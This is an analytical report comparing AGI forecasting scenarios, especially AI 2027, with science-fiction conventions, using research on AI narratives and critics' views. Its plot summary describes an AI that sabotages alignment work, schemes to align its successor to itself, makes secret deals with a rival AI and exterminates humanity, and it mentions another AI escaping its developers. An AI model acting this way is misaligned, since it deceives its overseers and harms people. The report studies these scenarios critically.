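# Science-fiction conventions in AGI forecasting scenarios

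## What is an AGI scenario forecast?

An AGI scenario forecast describes, with dates, one way artificial intelligence might develop, and its authors offer it as a serious guess about the future. It is written as a story in which companies release AI systems and governments react over months or years, usually until machines surpass people. The best-known example is *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, whose lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, millions of people have read the scenario, including US Vice President Vance.

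Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive work. Definitions vary, and the choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. Language models did most of the drafting for the review, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it. Other researchers have asked about machines that outperform humans at every task, or about the full automation of labour. In one 2023 survey, the median date for full automation was 69 years later than the median date for outperforming humans at every task.

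Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. In these scenarios, AGI often leads to superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, a rapid growth in capability from AI systems improving AI systems.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals other than those its developers intended. In *AI 2027*, a document called the Spec lists the intended goals and rules, and the company trains its models on it. The company cannot look inside a model to confirm that the training worked. A model that has internalized the rules may give the same answers in every test as one that obeys them only as a means to something else, and much of the plot depends on this.

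### Scenarios and other forecasts

Most published forecasts of AGI are numbers. Katja Grace and colleagues asked thousands of AI researchers in 2023 when machines would outperform humans at every task, and the median answer was 2047. Sarma and colleagues point out that this was 13 years earlier than the answer in a survey the year before, and that changing how the question is framed can shift such estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

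Prediction markets and crowd-forecasting sites combine the forecasts of their participants. Participants can revise their forecasts at any time, and written rules define what will count as the event. By 2025, the estimated wait for AGI on Metaculus, a site where users submit probabilities instead of placing bets, had fallen from 50 years to about five.

A trend extrapolation extends the curve of a measured quantity into the future. Kokotajlo and colleagues do this with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They estimate 3 × 10²³ for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, and project 4 × 10²⁷ for an imaginary successor. The projected increase over GPT-4 is a factor of 200, compared with about 67 from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Such a curve gives an amount of compute for each year, but a forecaster must also assume how much compute AGI needs to get a date for it.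 Models based on trends in compute and investment now give central estimates in the 2030s, as do prediction markets.

None of these methods predicts the events that lead to AGI. A median forecast of 2047 is compatible with any number of histories, which could differ in how many companies are involved, whether a theft occurs, and whether a president intervenes. A scenario writer has to choose one history and specify the order of events and the cause of each, but usually gives no probability for the sequence as a whole.

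Authors also mean some details of a scenario more seriously than others, though the details look alike on the page. Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted that the AI agents of mid-2025 would score 65% on OSWorld, a benchmark of basic computer tasks, and anyone can check that prediction. In the same story, the US Department of Defense signs a contract with the leading company, but they explain in a footnote that they are "not at all confident" about the form of the deal and picked one to be concrete.

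In government and military planning, "scenario" can also mean one of a set of futures against which officials test their policies. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five, which the publishers call "plausible and stretching". Nobody claims that any one of them will happen. Sarma and colleagues want officials to use AGI forecasts in the same way, just as defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Kokotajlo and colleagues also cite Taiwan war games as a precedent, but they call their scenario a "best guess" and give predictive accuracy as their goal, so it can be judged on whether its predictions come true, unlike a planning scenario.

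### The plot of *AI 2027*

The story opens in mid-2025 with clumsy AI assistants. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds AI chiefly to speed up AI research. By early 2026, its Agent-1 makes the company's algorithmic progress 50% faster. China, short of chips, gathers its best researchers around a fictional firm, DeepCent. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal Agent-2. In March, OpenBrain develops Agent-3, a superhuman programmer. By September, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of it.

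Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training rewarded success at tasks and could check honesty only in narrow areas, so it values success and treats the Spec as a constraint. It plans to align its successor, Agent-5, to itself. Agent-3, which helps monitor Agent-4, finds that copies of Agent-4 do better on some alignment tasks when someone adds random noise to them, which suggests they had been sabotaging the work. A whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government representatives must then decide whether to keep using Agent-4, when the evidence against it is circumstantial and DeepCent is two months behind.

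In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which wins the US government's trust and makes a secret deal with its Chinese counterpart. A joint system, Consensus-1, replaces them both under cover of a peace treaty. In 2030 it kills nearly all humans with biological weapons, then colonises space.

In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers cut the link between Agent-4's copies, catch them in contradictory lies and shut the system down. They then build Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read in English. Its descendant Safer-4, superintelligent by April 2028 and loyal to its makers, negotiates a treaty with China's misaligned AI. In 2030 the AIs help bring down the Chinese Communist Party, and people settle the solar system under a world government that the United States controls.

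Kokotajlo and colleagues finished the race ending of *AI 2027* first, then added the slowdown ending to depict a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. They say that the slowdown ending makes optimistic technical assumptions. They call it their best guess at how people might "successfully muddle through", and stress that it is not a plan they endorse. It is not straightforwardly happy either, because a handful of executives and officials end up in charge of the AIs. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

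### The year in the title

A forecaster's modal year for AGI is the single year in which they think it is most likely to arrive. The median is the year by which they think there is a 50% chance that it will have arrived. The median tends to be later than the mode, because AGI could arrive a few years before the most likely date or many decades after it.

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 12% in 2028, 9% in 2029 and 7% in 2030, and spreads the remaining 49% over later years. The modal, or most likely, year is 2027, but the chance of AGI by the end of that year is only 23%. The median year is 2030, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%.

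*AI 2027* tells a story in which OpenBrain announces AGI in July 2027. In a November 2025 note, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their modal year at the time of publication and that their medians were "somewhat longer". They therefore gave AGI by the end of 2027 less than an even chance when they published the scenario. The launch announcement, *Introducing AI 2027* on co-author Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, included a hint of this in its subtitle: "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

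The modal year in a forecast can stay almost fixed while the median moves by most of a decade. In the comments on *AI 2027*, a reader who had rerun the team's timeline model with different assumptions about how long a task AI could already complete complained that the answer hardly changed. A member of the team replied that the medians in the reader's graph ranged from 2027 to 2035, while the mode stayed around 2027 or 2028. He attributed the stable mode to an expected slowdown in investment and research growth around 2029, though he later conceded that the model behaved unreasonably when the starting task length was very short.

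Kokotajlo and colleagues treat the pace of events differently from the date. In an appendix, they describe what happens during 2027, when AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks, as roughly their median guess. They think this progress could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower. They consider the scenario much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it, because until then they could mostly extend straight trend lines.

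### Forecasts, illustrations and plans

Five other texts serve as comparisons, and their authors do not all claim to be predicting anything.

Two of them are dated forecasts. Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021) goes year by year from 2022 to 2026 and ends well before AGI, in a world with useful AI assistants and an internet split into rival zones of censorship and propaganda. He called it as realistic as he could manage, and expected the world to diverge from it quickly. The title once included the words "Daniel's median future", which uses the term loosely, since a sequence of events has no median in the way a date does. *Situational Awareness* (2024) is a series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher. He extends trends in compute and algorithms to argue that AGI by 2027 is plausible, then describes an intelligence explosion and a government takeover of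 the leading AI project. The series has dates and a direction but is mostly argument, so it is a useful contrast to the others.

The middle part of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the story of Sable, an AI that escapes its developers' control and causes human extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares claim to know the outcome but not how it would come about, and they offer the story as an illustration of one way it could happen.

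*The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), presents five scenarios as illustrations for planning. CFG sorted them by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or many control the most advanced AI, and gave each two endings. In "Plateau", developers run short of good training data and investors lose confidence. It ends either with cheap, modest AI spreading through daily life or with a wave of automated hacking. The scenarios also include dates and invented companies, but CFG calls them "plausible trajectories" and intends them for testing policy.

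The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", in July 2026. The group calls the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, the American and Chinese governments act together to hold back superintelligence until 2040, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group recommends such a deal in earnest. The plan also includes a forecast that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without this intervention.

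These texts are not independent of one another. Kokotajlo played a leading part in three of the six, including *AI 2027*, and CFG took informal feedback from existing scenario projects, also including *AI 2027*. If the same device appears in several texts, the authors may have borrowed it from each other rather than from science fiction, or reached it by the same reasoning about AI.

Close reading of scenarios beside novels and films can largely show whether they use the conventions of fiction, meaning devices of plot, character and setting that readers recognise from other stories. These conventions may distort judgment by making readers too confident, or by leading authors to prefer a development because it makes a better story. Testing for such distortion requires evidence about what people believe before and after reading, and about how the forecasts turned out. A resemblance to fiction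 does not prove distortion, because real events can resemble fiction too. For example, an accurate history of the Cuban missile crisis has two rival powers, thirteen days and a few decisions on which everything seems to depend.

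## What has research found about stories of intelligent machines?

A critic who says a forecast resembles science fiction needs a fair account of what science fiction about AI is usually like. Otherwise, the critic could too easily pick the two or three films that match. Much of the research comes from the AI Narratives project, which the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge ran with the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences.

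### The AI Narratives project

Between May 2017 and May 2018, the organisers held four workshops for more than 150 people, including AI researchers, scholars of literature and film, historians, journalists and politicians. The first workshop was about which stories about intelligent machines are most common and where they come from. In the second, scientists who had taken part in public arguments over nuclear power, genetically modified crops and climate change described how stories had affected those debates. The third was about how stories influence the development of AI, and the fourth was about what science communicators and artists could do about that influence.

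The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) reports the conclusions of expert workshops. Its use of "narrative" includes news reports and scientists' public statements as well as novels and films. It is not presented as a systematic review, so many of its generalisations rest on the judgment of the experts who attended.

Research has found that popular fiction usually gives intelligent machines a human body. People take themselves as the model of intelligence, and they imagine machines doing work that humans now do. Film and television also need roles that actors can play. The oldest known example is in the *Iliad*, where the god Hephaestus makes golden attendants that can think and speak. Fewer stories feature intelligent machines without bodies. In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops*, humanity depends on a single machine system that people worship until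 it fails, and in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, benevolent artificial Minds govern society.

*AI 2027* is closer to this smaller group. Agent-4 exists only as software on a company's computers and has no face. A scenario that simply copied the popular image of AI would probably have featured humanoid robots, but bodiless machines are familiar enough from novels that fiction could still have influenced *AI 2027*.

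Popular portrayals also tend towards extremes. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", the robots destroy their masters, and writers have retold the story many times since. Non-fiction can be extreme too. In 2014 Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and that most people would hope for an end to war, disease and poverty. According to the Royal Society, dark versions are more common partly because conflict holds an audience's attention, while a perfect world makes a dull story. There is also a commercial reason, since studios prefer to finance films that resemble earlier successes. Scenario authors do not depend on ticket sales, but they want readers, so they may face some of the same pressure.

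The finding about control has a firmer basis because it draws on a large collection of texts. Gabriel Recchia, a Cambridge researcher, analysed the Open Subtitles Corpus, which holds more than 100,000 film subtitles, and found that control, or the loss of it, recurs in films about AI. The Royal Society had noticed the same concern when it brought the public and scientists together to discuss machine learning. Whether people felt positive or negative about the technology depended largely on how much control they thought anyone would have over it.

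The workshops also concluded that the stories were far removed from the technology. Most dealt with a small part of current research, or with things that were "decades if not centuries away". Inflated hopes can damage a field when they aren't met. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted in 1954 that nuclear electricity would be "too cheap to meter", and opponents of nuclear power were still quoting him decades later. Exaggerated fears can draw attention away from existing problems, such as biased or unreliable software. They can also be useful. Some participants thought fear of nuclear accidents had helped make engineers build safety into their work.

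The estimate of "decades if not centuries" dates from 2018, and forecasters have since moved their dates for AGI much closer. They could be wrong, but anyone who now says that stories about superhuman machines have lost touch with the technology has to compare them with today's technology. The 2018 comparison is not enough to judge a scenario published in 2025.

### Four hopes and four fears

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who co-wrote the Royal Society publication, went on to survey a larger set of 300 fictional and non-fictional works. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019) sorts what people hope and fear from AI into four pairs. Cave and Dihal present these as only some of the fundamental hopes and fears.

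Cave and Dihal pair four hopes for AI with four fears. The first hope is immortality, or at least a much longer life through AI-driven medicine, and the matching fear is inhumanity, the loss of one's identity as the body becomes more machine than human. The second hope is ease, a life free of work, and the fear is obsolescence, or becoming redundant. The third hope is gratification, in which AI satisfies people's desires, including the desire for company. The fear is alienation, in which people come to prefer machines to one another. The last hope is dominance, or power over others through better weapons and defences, and the fear is an uprising, in which AI turns against the people it was supposed to serve.

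Each hope leads to the next. Someone who expects to live a long time wants to be free of drudgery, then pleasant ways to spend the free time, and finally the power to protect this way of life.

Cave and Dihal argue that each hope is unstable, because the conditions that would fulfil it also make the fear possible. In a lecture summary for Cambridge's Institute of Continuing Education, Dihal explains that a machine that could do everything people hope for would need humanlike qualities, which would give it enough autonomy to refuse. For example, a mechanical servant that can handle any household emergency has to make its own decisions, and its owner cannot be sure in advance that they will be right. Whether a story ends in the hope or the fear therefore depends on whether people can control the machine.

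AI safety researchers make much the same argument about real systems. OpenBrain values Agent-4 because it can do research that no human could do or fully check, which is also why the company struggles to tell whether Agent-4 is sabotaging the work. A novel and a forecast may therefore share this pattern because both authors reasoned correctly about depending on something more capable than themselves.

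### The stories and the British public

In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal tested how well the British public knew the eight hopes and fears. They surveyed 1,078 people online from a panel that a market research agency ran for the BBC, and weighted the answers to represent the UK population. The 85% who had heard of AI then answered the detailed questions.

Respondents saw one sentence for each hope or fear, in random order and without any sign that the sentences came in pairs. The sentence for uprising was "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us." For each sentence, respondents said whether they had come across the idea in the media or in conversation, then rated how they felt about it and how likely it was on a scale from 1 to 10. In the table, scores of 8 to 10 count as "excited" or "likely" and scores of 1 to 3 as "concerned" or "unlikely".

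| Hope or fear | Had heard of it | Excited | Concerned | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% | 28% |
| Inhumanity | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% | 30% |
| Ease | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% | 5% |
| Obsolescence | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% | 12% |
| Gratification | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% | 26% |
| Alienation | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% | 25% |
| Dominance | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% | 7% |
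| Uprising | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% | 16% |

Only ease and immortality excited more people than they worried. The reverse was true of gratification and dominance, which Cave and Dihal had classed as hopes. The sentence for gratification described a perfect friend who is always ready to listen, and respondents seem to have seen the drawback without a prompt. Cave and colleagues take this as some support for the idea that people recognise the same situation behind each hope and its corresponding fear.

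They also write that most respondents thought ease, dominance, obsolescence and uprising likely to come true, which overstates their figures. More people called each of the four likely than unlikely, but the share calling it likely was below half in every case. For uprising, 30% called it likely, 16% called it unlikely, and the rest were in the middle or undecided.

The sentences for obsolescence and alienation overlapped by mistake. The obsolescence sentence mentioned not only jobs but also relationships and socialising, which belonged under alienation, so answers to one may have affected answers to the other. The survey also predates the public release of ChatGPT, and Britons who have since used a chatbot every day might answer differently.

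In the survey by Cave and colleagues, 44% of respondents had already heard that computers might become more powerful than people, so a forecast scenario about a machine takeover would not have been new to them. The results don't show where they had met the idea. When asked to describe AI to a friend, 25% of the 622 people who answered mentioned robots, but only 14 people mentioned fiction. The film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* came up six times and *The Terminator* twice. Women were less likely than men to have heard of immortality, dominance or uprising. The researchers suggest that this may be because these ideas are common in science fiction, which publishers long aimed at adolescent boys. If so, the difference would be indirect evidence that fiction spreads these ideas, but the researchers did not ask what people read or watched.

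Nearly 62% of respondents disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. Some said nobody would ask them, and others said the technology would advance whatever anyone did. *AI 2027* puts ordinary people in a similar position, since a committee of ten makes the decision that both endings depend on.

### Missing stories

Twenty-five academics gave online interviews in the summer of 2020 about the stories that dominate public discussion of AI and the ones they thought were missing. They worked in fields ranging from computing and engineering to literature and education. Most described the dominant stories as polarised. In the hopeful versions, AI solves every problem or has almost magical powers, and in the frightening ones it threatens the human race or the listener's job and safety.

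Participants felt there were too few stories about ordinary uses of AI. One pointed to factories, farms, supply chains and postal sorting, where AI had brought small improvements that few outsiders saw. More than half wanted to hear more about AI as a tool for artists and musicians. Others suggested stories about teaching, health care, or communities that suffer from biased police software. Several blamed the shortage on technology companies that profit from overselling their products, and others on news media that need dramatic headlines.

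These interviews show only what specialists believed about the stories in circulation, because nobody counted the stories themselves. The specialists' beliefs about the technology are also out of date. Almost all of them thought superintelligence belonged in fiction, and one said that no existing system came close to doing what most humans can do. By contrast, in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the typical AI researcher expected machines to outperform people at every task within a few decades.

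The interviewees' complaint that stories neglect ordinary uses of AI still applies to much of *AI 2027*, where everyday AI is mostly background to events at OpenBrain and in Washington. It applies less to scenario writing as a whole. For example, the quieter ending of "Plateau", from the Centre for Future Generations, is close to what the interviewees asked for. But an author who expects superintelligence within a few years has good reason to write little about uses such as postal sorting, and the interviews are not evidence about whether that expectation is correct.

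### *AI 2027* in the four pairs

Dominance and uprising fit *AI 2027* best. OpenBrain and the US government want the most advanced AI partly because it gives them an advantage over China, and the committee finds it hard to stop using Agent-4 because DeepCent is close behind. In the race ending, the Americans lose control of the system because it is as powerful as they wanted it to be. This is the instability that Cave and Dihal describe, in which the hope of dominance leads to an uprising.

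The hope of dominance comes true in the slowdown ending, which leaves the United States in control of a world government. Many readers will find this outcome frightening too, because so few people control the AIs. The category of dominance applies no matter who holds the power. The survey respondents were twice as likely to be worried by dominance as excited by it, and they may have been thinking about who would hold that power.

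Ease and obsolescence fit well but matter less to the plot. AI throws the job market for junior programmers into turmoil in late 2026, and Agent-4 later outperforms even the best AI researchers. By 2029 in the slowdown ending, robots are commonplace and a basic income has helped end poverty. The human extinction in the race ending goes beyond obsolescence, because Consensus-1 kills people who stand in the way of its expansion.

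Immortality and inhumanity play only a small part. The slowdown ending includes cures for many diseases, but nobody's wish for a longer life drives the story. In the race ending, robots scan the brains of the dead after the extinction and store copies for later study or revival. This resembles an extreme form of the fear of inhumanity, but in Cave and Dihal's pairing people bring inhumanity on themselves by trying to live longer, which these victims did not do.

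Gratification and alienation fit worst. In mid-2027 a tenth of Americans consider an AI a close friend, but neither ending turns on this.

Much of what makes *AI 2027* a forecast falls outside the four pairs. They do not cover predicted benchmark scores or dates, so the classification would be the same if the events took fifty years instead of five. They also leave out how one event leads to another, including the roles of the leaked memo and the 6–4 vote. Because the pairs describe what AI might do for people or to them, they barely apply to the secret deal between Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart, which are both machines.

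### Limits of the comparison

The four pairs are so broad that accurate news stories would fit them too. A report on drug discovery belongs under immortality, one on layoffs under obsolescence, one on companion chatbots under gratification or alienation, and one on military drones under dominance. Even the quiet ending of "Plateau" is a modest case of ease. If nearly any account of powerful AI fits the pairs, *AI 2027* fitting them is very weak evidence that its authors borrowed from fiction. *AI 2027* fits gratification and alienation poorly, which is slightly more informative because it shows that Kokotajlo and colleagues concentrated on power and control. Recchia found that films about AI often do the same, but anyone worried about misalignment would also concentrate on those themes.

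A machine takeover in fiction can also stand for something else. A playwright may use a robot revolt to write about factory workers, whereas Kokotajlo and colleagues mean the takeover in *AI 2027* literally, as something that could happen to the reader. A list of themes would put both under the same label. In *Orga is not Mecha*, Heffernan (2023) objects to literal readings of fiction about AI and traces the idea of AI as an existential risk to fictional origins. She criticises a literary scholar for assuming that people will one day share the earth with sentient robots, a belief she thinks comes from fiction and has no basis in science. Even if she is right about the origins of the idea of existential risk, the case for that risk depends on arguments about how real systems behave.

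The findings come mostly from English-language and Western material. The Royal Society notes that most intelligent machines in Japanese fiction also have bodies, but they are more often portrayed as friends or tools. British newspapers often illustrate articles on AI safety with the killer robot from *The Terminator*, while the best-known machine in Japan is Doraemon, a friendly blue robot cat. The Leverhulme Centre later began a Global AI Narratives project to study such differences. Western stories are a reasonable comparison for the six scenario texts in this report, which are all in English and come from the United States and Europe, but they are a poor basis for claims about how people everywhere imagine AI or what Japanese readers would find familiar in *AI 2027*.

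None of these studies examines a dated forecast of AGI, and all of them appeared before *AI 2027*. Applying the four pairs to it therefore goes beyond what Cave and Dihal tested. The Royal Society recommended research into forecasting methods and the use of scenarios in the sciences, to learn how to write plausible accounts of the future. It concluded from the history of nuclear power that public debate benefits from a range of credible scenarios on which the main interested parties agree. The five futures from the Centre for Future Generations are closer to such a range than *AI 2027*, whose two endings share one best guess about everything up to the committee's vote.

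## How are the scenarios written, and are they fiction?

### Where the form came from

The word "scenario" came into strategy from the film business, where it meant the outline of a proposed film. In the mid-twentieth century, the humourist and screenwriter Leo Rosten also did work for RAND, then the research arm of the US Air Force. According to Mechanical Dolphin's *Scenarios, cinema, and the horizon of dreams* (2024), Rosten applied the word to his RAND colleagues' projections of the future.

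Herman Kahn, a RAND strategist, made the method famous, and SRI's *Scenario planning* notes that he is widely credited with originating it. Farsight's *the eccentric world of herman kahn* explains that theory mattered so much in his work because nobody had fought the kind of war he was planning for, so generals had little experience to offer. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe a similar problem. They compare predicting superhuman AI in 2027 to predicting a third world war in 2027, but think superhuman AI is even further from any past case.

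Kahn later wrote long-range forecasts, including *The Year 2000* (1967). The SF Encyclopedia's entry on him, *Kahn, Herman*, describes him as about as accurate as science fiction writers. This is an editorial judgment, not a count of correct and incorrect predictions, but it is a reason to doubt that a serious purpose makes a forecast accurate.

Novelists were writing histories of the future before RAND existed. Olaf Stapledon's *Last and First Men* (1930) follows humanity through two billion years and eighteen human species, with time charts and few individual characters. Stapledon tried to keep the book consistent with the science of his day, but wrote in his preface that he was not trying to prophesy.

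*AI 2027* descends directly from a two-day online workshop that Kokotajlo and Katja Grace held in June 2021 for AI Impacts, a small think tank that forecasts AI. According to *Vignettes workshop* (Kokotajlo, 2021), participants were to write plausible future histories, criticise the implausible parts of each other's work, then revise and repeat. A typical criticism might be that the US government would surely have stepped in by that point. One aim listed in AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) is to check that abstract views about AI, including predictions of extinction, have at least one plausible concrete version.

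Participants understood the task differently. In *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, Kokotajlo recalled that he and some others wrote dated timelines that started in the present. Many others wrote ordinary short stories with a main character, such as one about a day in 2035 in the life of a woman with an AI husband.

*What 2026 looks like* grew out of that workshop. Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that history had happened, and continued year by year. He contrasted this with most stories, whose authors start from an ending and arrange events to reach it. He admitted that he had to make a lot up, and that he sometimes kept an event he found implausible because he could think of nothing better. He began a chapter on 2027 in which AI takes over, but found takeover hard to write about and never finished it.

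### How the team wrote *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and the forecaster Eli Lifland worked alone for a couple of months before others joined. They used the 2021 method, writing about the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they were not trying to reach any particular ending.

When the story reached the most extreme events of 2027, the *AI 2027* team paused to run war games, also called tabletop exercises. In each one, 8 to 14 people spend about four hours simulating the development of AGI. Past players include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. Kokotajlo told Sun that the team considered turning one game directly into the scenario, but decided to write its own story and take ideas from the games. The published number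 of exercises varies from "more than a dozen" on the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page to about 25 on the front page of *AI 2027*.

More than 100 people commented on a draft of *AI 2027* in December 2024. The team spent the next few months responding to the comments and building the website, while Scott Alexander rewrote the text several times to make it more engaging. The published credits attribute the fun parts of the story to him and the boring parts to the other writers. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander was more modest, saying he could not take credit for the forecast or even for most of the writing.

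### Where storytelling could change the content

Storytelling had the most room to affect the forecast during drafting. A forecaster who is unsure when something will happen can publish a range, but someone writing a story has to pick a date. Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027* points out how wide some of the ranges behind the scenario were. Once AI can do the work of a top programmer, it still has to become cheap and fast enough to use in bulk. Lifland's 80% confidence interval for how long that would take ran from one month to four years, but the story gives only one date.

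The writers also had to fill gaps where they had no strong view. Vice President Vance wins the 2028 election in the story because the team asked people in Washington what they expected, found nobody knew, and picked a best guess. They left out other details to keep the story short. For example, they write in the AI Futures Project's *Footnotes* to the scenario that they expect OpenBrain to release models more often than the story shows.

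Authors can be reluctant to revise a long story because it is hard work. When Kokotajlo's median forecast moved later, to 2028, during the project, the team kept the story in 2027, partly because that was still the year he thought most likely and partly, as Alexander admitted, because it "would be annoying to change".

The war games could supply events that the writers had not thought of, but they could not test the part of the story before April 2027, when each game starts. At that point an American company has just built a superhuman programmer and China has stolen a copy, so the players cannot explore whether such a programmer might arrive in 2035 instead, or never. Every game includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate to world war. In both published endings, the United States and China reach a treaty. The writers had to choose among such outcomes, and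 their general account of the method does not explain each choice.

Comments from readers could make the draft more realistic, especially on subjects outside the team's expertise. But the 100 readers include people who read very little of it. The team thanks Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about language models, who says he read "a little piece" of the draft.

The slowdown ending of AI 2027 is the clearest case of a plot shaping events. The writers explain in a footnote that it was harder to write than the first ending because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult situation. They chose a kind of ending and looked for events that led to it, an approach Kokotajlo had criticised in 2021. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a good outcome is possible, but it gives less reason to think the events are likely.

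Alexander's rewriting is the step most likely to have changed only the wording, and both he and Kokotajlo describe it that way. But rewording can add a claim. In one passage, the President is troubled because flatterers have betrayed him before, and he wonders whether the AIs are doing the same. If Alexander added this reason for suspicion, rather than taking it from the earlier draft, he added a small prediction about how a president would think.

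Outsiders would need the drafts from before and after the rewriting to know which happened, but the team's published accounts describe the steps without including those drafts. Kokotajlo and colleagues were revising the content in response to comments while Alexander was rewriting, so even comparing the December draft with the final text would not separate his changes from theirs.

### Writing as a way to think

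Kokotajlo defends scenarios partly because people learn from writing them. His favourite example comes from a war game in which players asked their advanced AIs to build a reliable lie detector. The team had not considered this, but thought AIs that were better than human researchers and worked 50 times as fast could probably do it.

The players then worked out the consequences. The American and Chinese presidents each doubted that the other side would keep a treaty. With a lie detector, each country could question the other's leaders every day about whether they knew of any violation. Cheating would then have to happen without the chain of command noticing, so a treaty that had seemed unenforceable became possible. The president in the game also used the device to test the loyalty of people around him. Many failed, which led to a coup and a countercoup.

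A survey asking for the year of AGI would not have raised any of this. The example shows that one invention could make international agreements easier and domestic politics more dangerous at the same time. It is useful even if the coup is unlikely, but it depends on the lie detector working, which the players assumed.

Writing a scenario can by itself lead its author to notice things they had not considered. When Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario got to hundreds of millions of people talking to chatbots, he realised that they would ask the chatbots about their feelings, so he had to decide what companies would train the chatbots to say. In a later unpublished scenario, he noticed that companies just behind the leader in an intelligence explosion would have a selfish reason to demand safety rules.

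Kokotajlo defended scenarios more generally to Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, calling them a complement to ordinary forecasts, not a substitute. People who argue about "fast" and "slow" progress often mean different things, and writing out two stories shows where they actually disagree. Writing can also reveal that a future the author believed in has plot holes nobody can fix. Or an author may find that every step towards a future they had dismissed makes sense, and take it more seriously.

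The last of these benefits is harder to assess than the others. An author may find a future more plausible after writing about it because the work uncovered good reasons, or because anything becomes easier to believe after months of imagining it in detail. The author may not be able to tell which happened. Outside critics can help, which is a good reason for the rounds of comments that both the workshop and *AI 2027* used.

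### The dispute over genre

Marcus accepts that superhuman AI could be dangerous and that governments are unprepared for it, but he calls *AI 2027* fiction. In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, he argues that the scenario's narrative techniques persuade readers, which its forecasting cannot do. He thanks the novelist Ewan Morrison for helping him identify the scenario's literary devices.

Marcus's main complaint is that each agent is far more capable than the one before, but the story does not explain how anyone could build it. Agent-2 improves every day by training on synthetic data (data that other AI systems produce). Marcus agrees that this works for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. He sees no equivalent for questions such as how a 30% tariff would affect the world economy. He thinks the story hides such gaps by moving from engineering to politics. At one point,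 for example, it reports that the President's advisers consider AGI imminent instead of explaining how Agent-3 works. He also argues that a chain of unlikely steps is even less likely than each step alone.

One defence of *AI 2027* is that its argument is in the research supplements, which contain estimates and models that people can dispute. The reviewer for Inference Magazine disputed the estimate that automated programmers would make AI research five times faster. The reviewer expected a speed-up of 1.2 to 3 times, because laboratories are short of computing power for experiments and more programmers would not fix that. This disagreement would make little sense if the scenario were only a thriller.

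A forecaster doesn't always need to know the mechanism. Someone who knew how to build Agent-3 would already be close to having it, and people correctly predicted decades of faster computer chips without knowing how engineers would make them. But a forecast based on a trend needs good reasons to expect the trend to continue, and Marcus doubts those reasons too. He calls the appendix on programming "thoughtful", but points out that only one of its three forecasts gives at least a 50% chance of a superhuman coder by 2027. His criticism is strongest as a claim about presentation, because the supplements show considerable uncertainty and someone who reads only the story will miss much of it.

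In *AI Doomerist Fandoms and Why We Call it Fan Fiction* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender compares *AI 2027* to fan fiction, in which writers borrow characters and settings from someone else's work. She says fan fiction can be excellent, but she objects to where *AI 2027* got its imagined world. In her view, *AI 2027* takes that world from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and writers with related ideas about the far future, and relies on readers already knowing its logic. She calls the result "dishonest or disguised" because it is presented as original and as non-fiction, and because it was written to influence policymakers.

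Bender is right that *AI 2027* builds on an existing body of thought. Many of the people its authors thank work on AI safety, and if they share the authors' assumptions, their comments may have left those assumptions unchallenged. But researchers in every field build on earlier work and write for readers who know it. To show that the borrowed ideas are fictional, a critic has to show that they are false or unsupported, and the comparison with fan fiction does not do that. Kokotajlo also makes the comparison, inviting people who disagree with him to write their own "fanfiction" that branches off from *AI 2027*.

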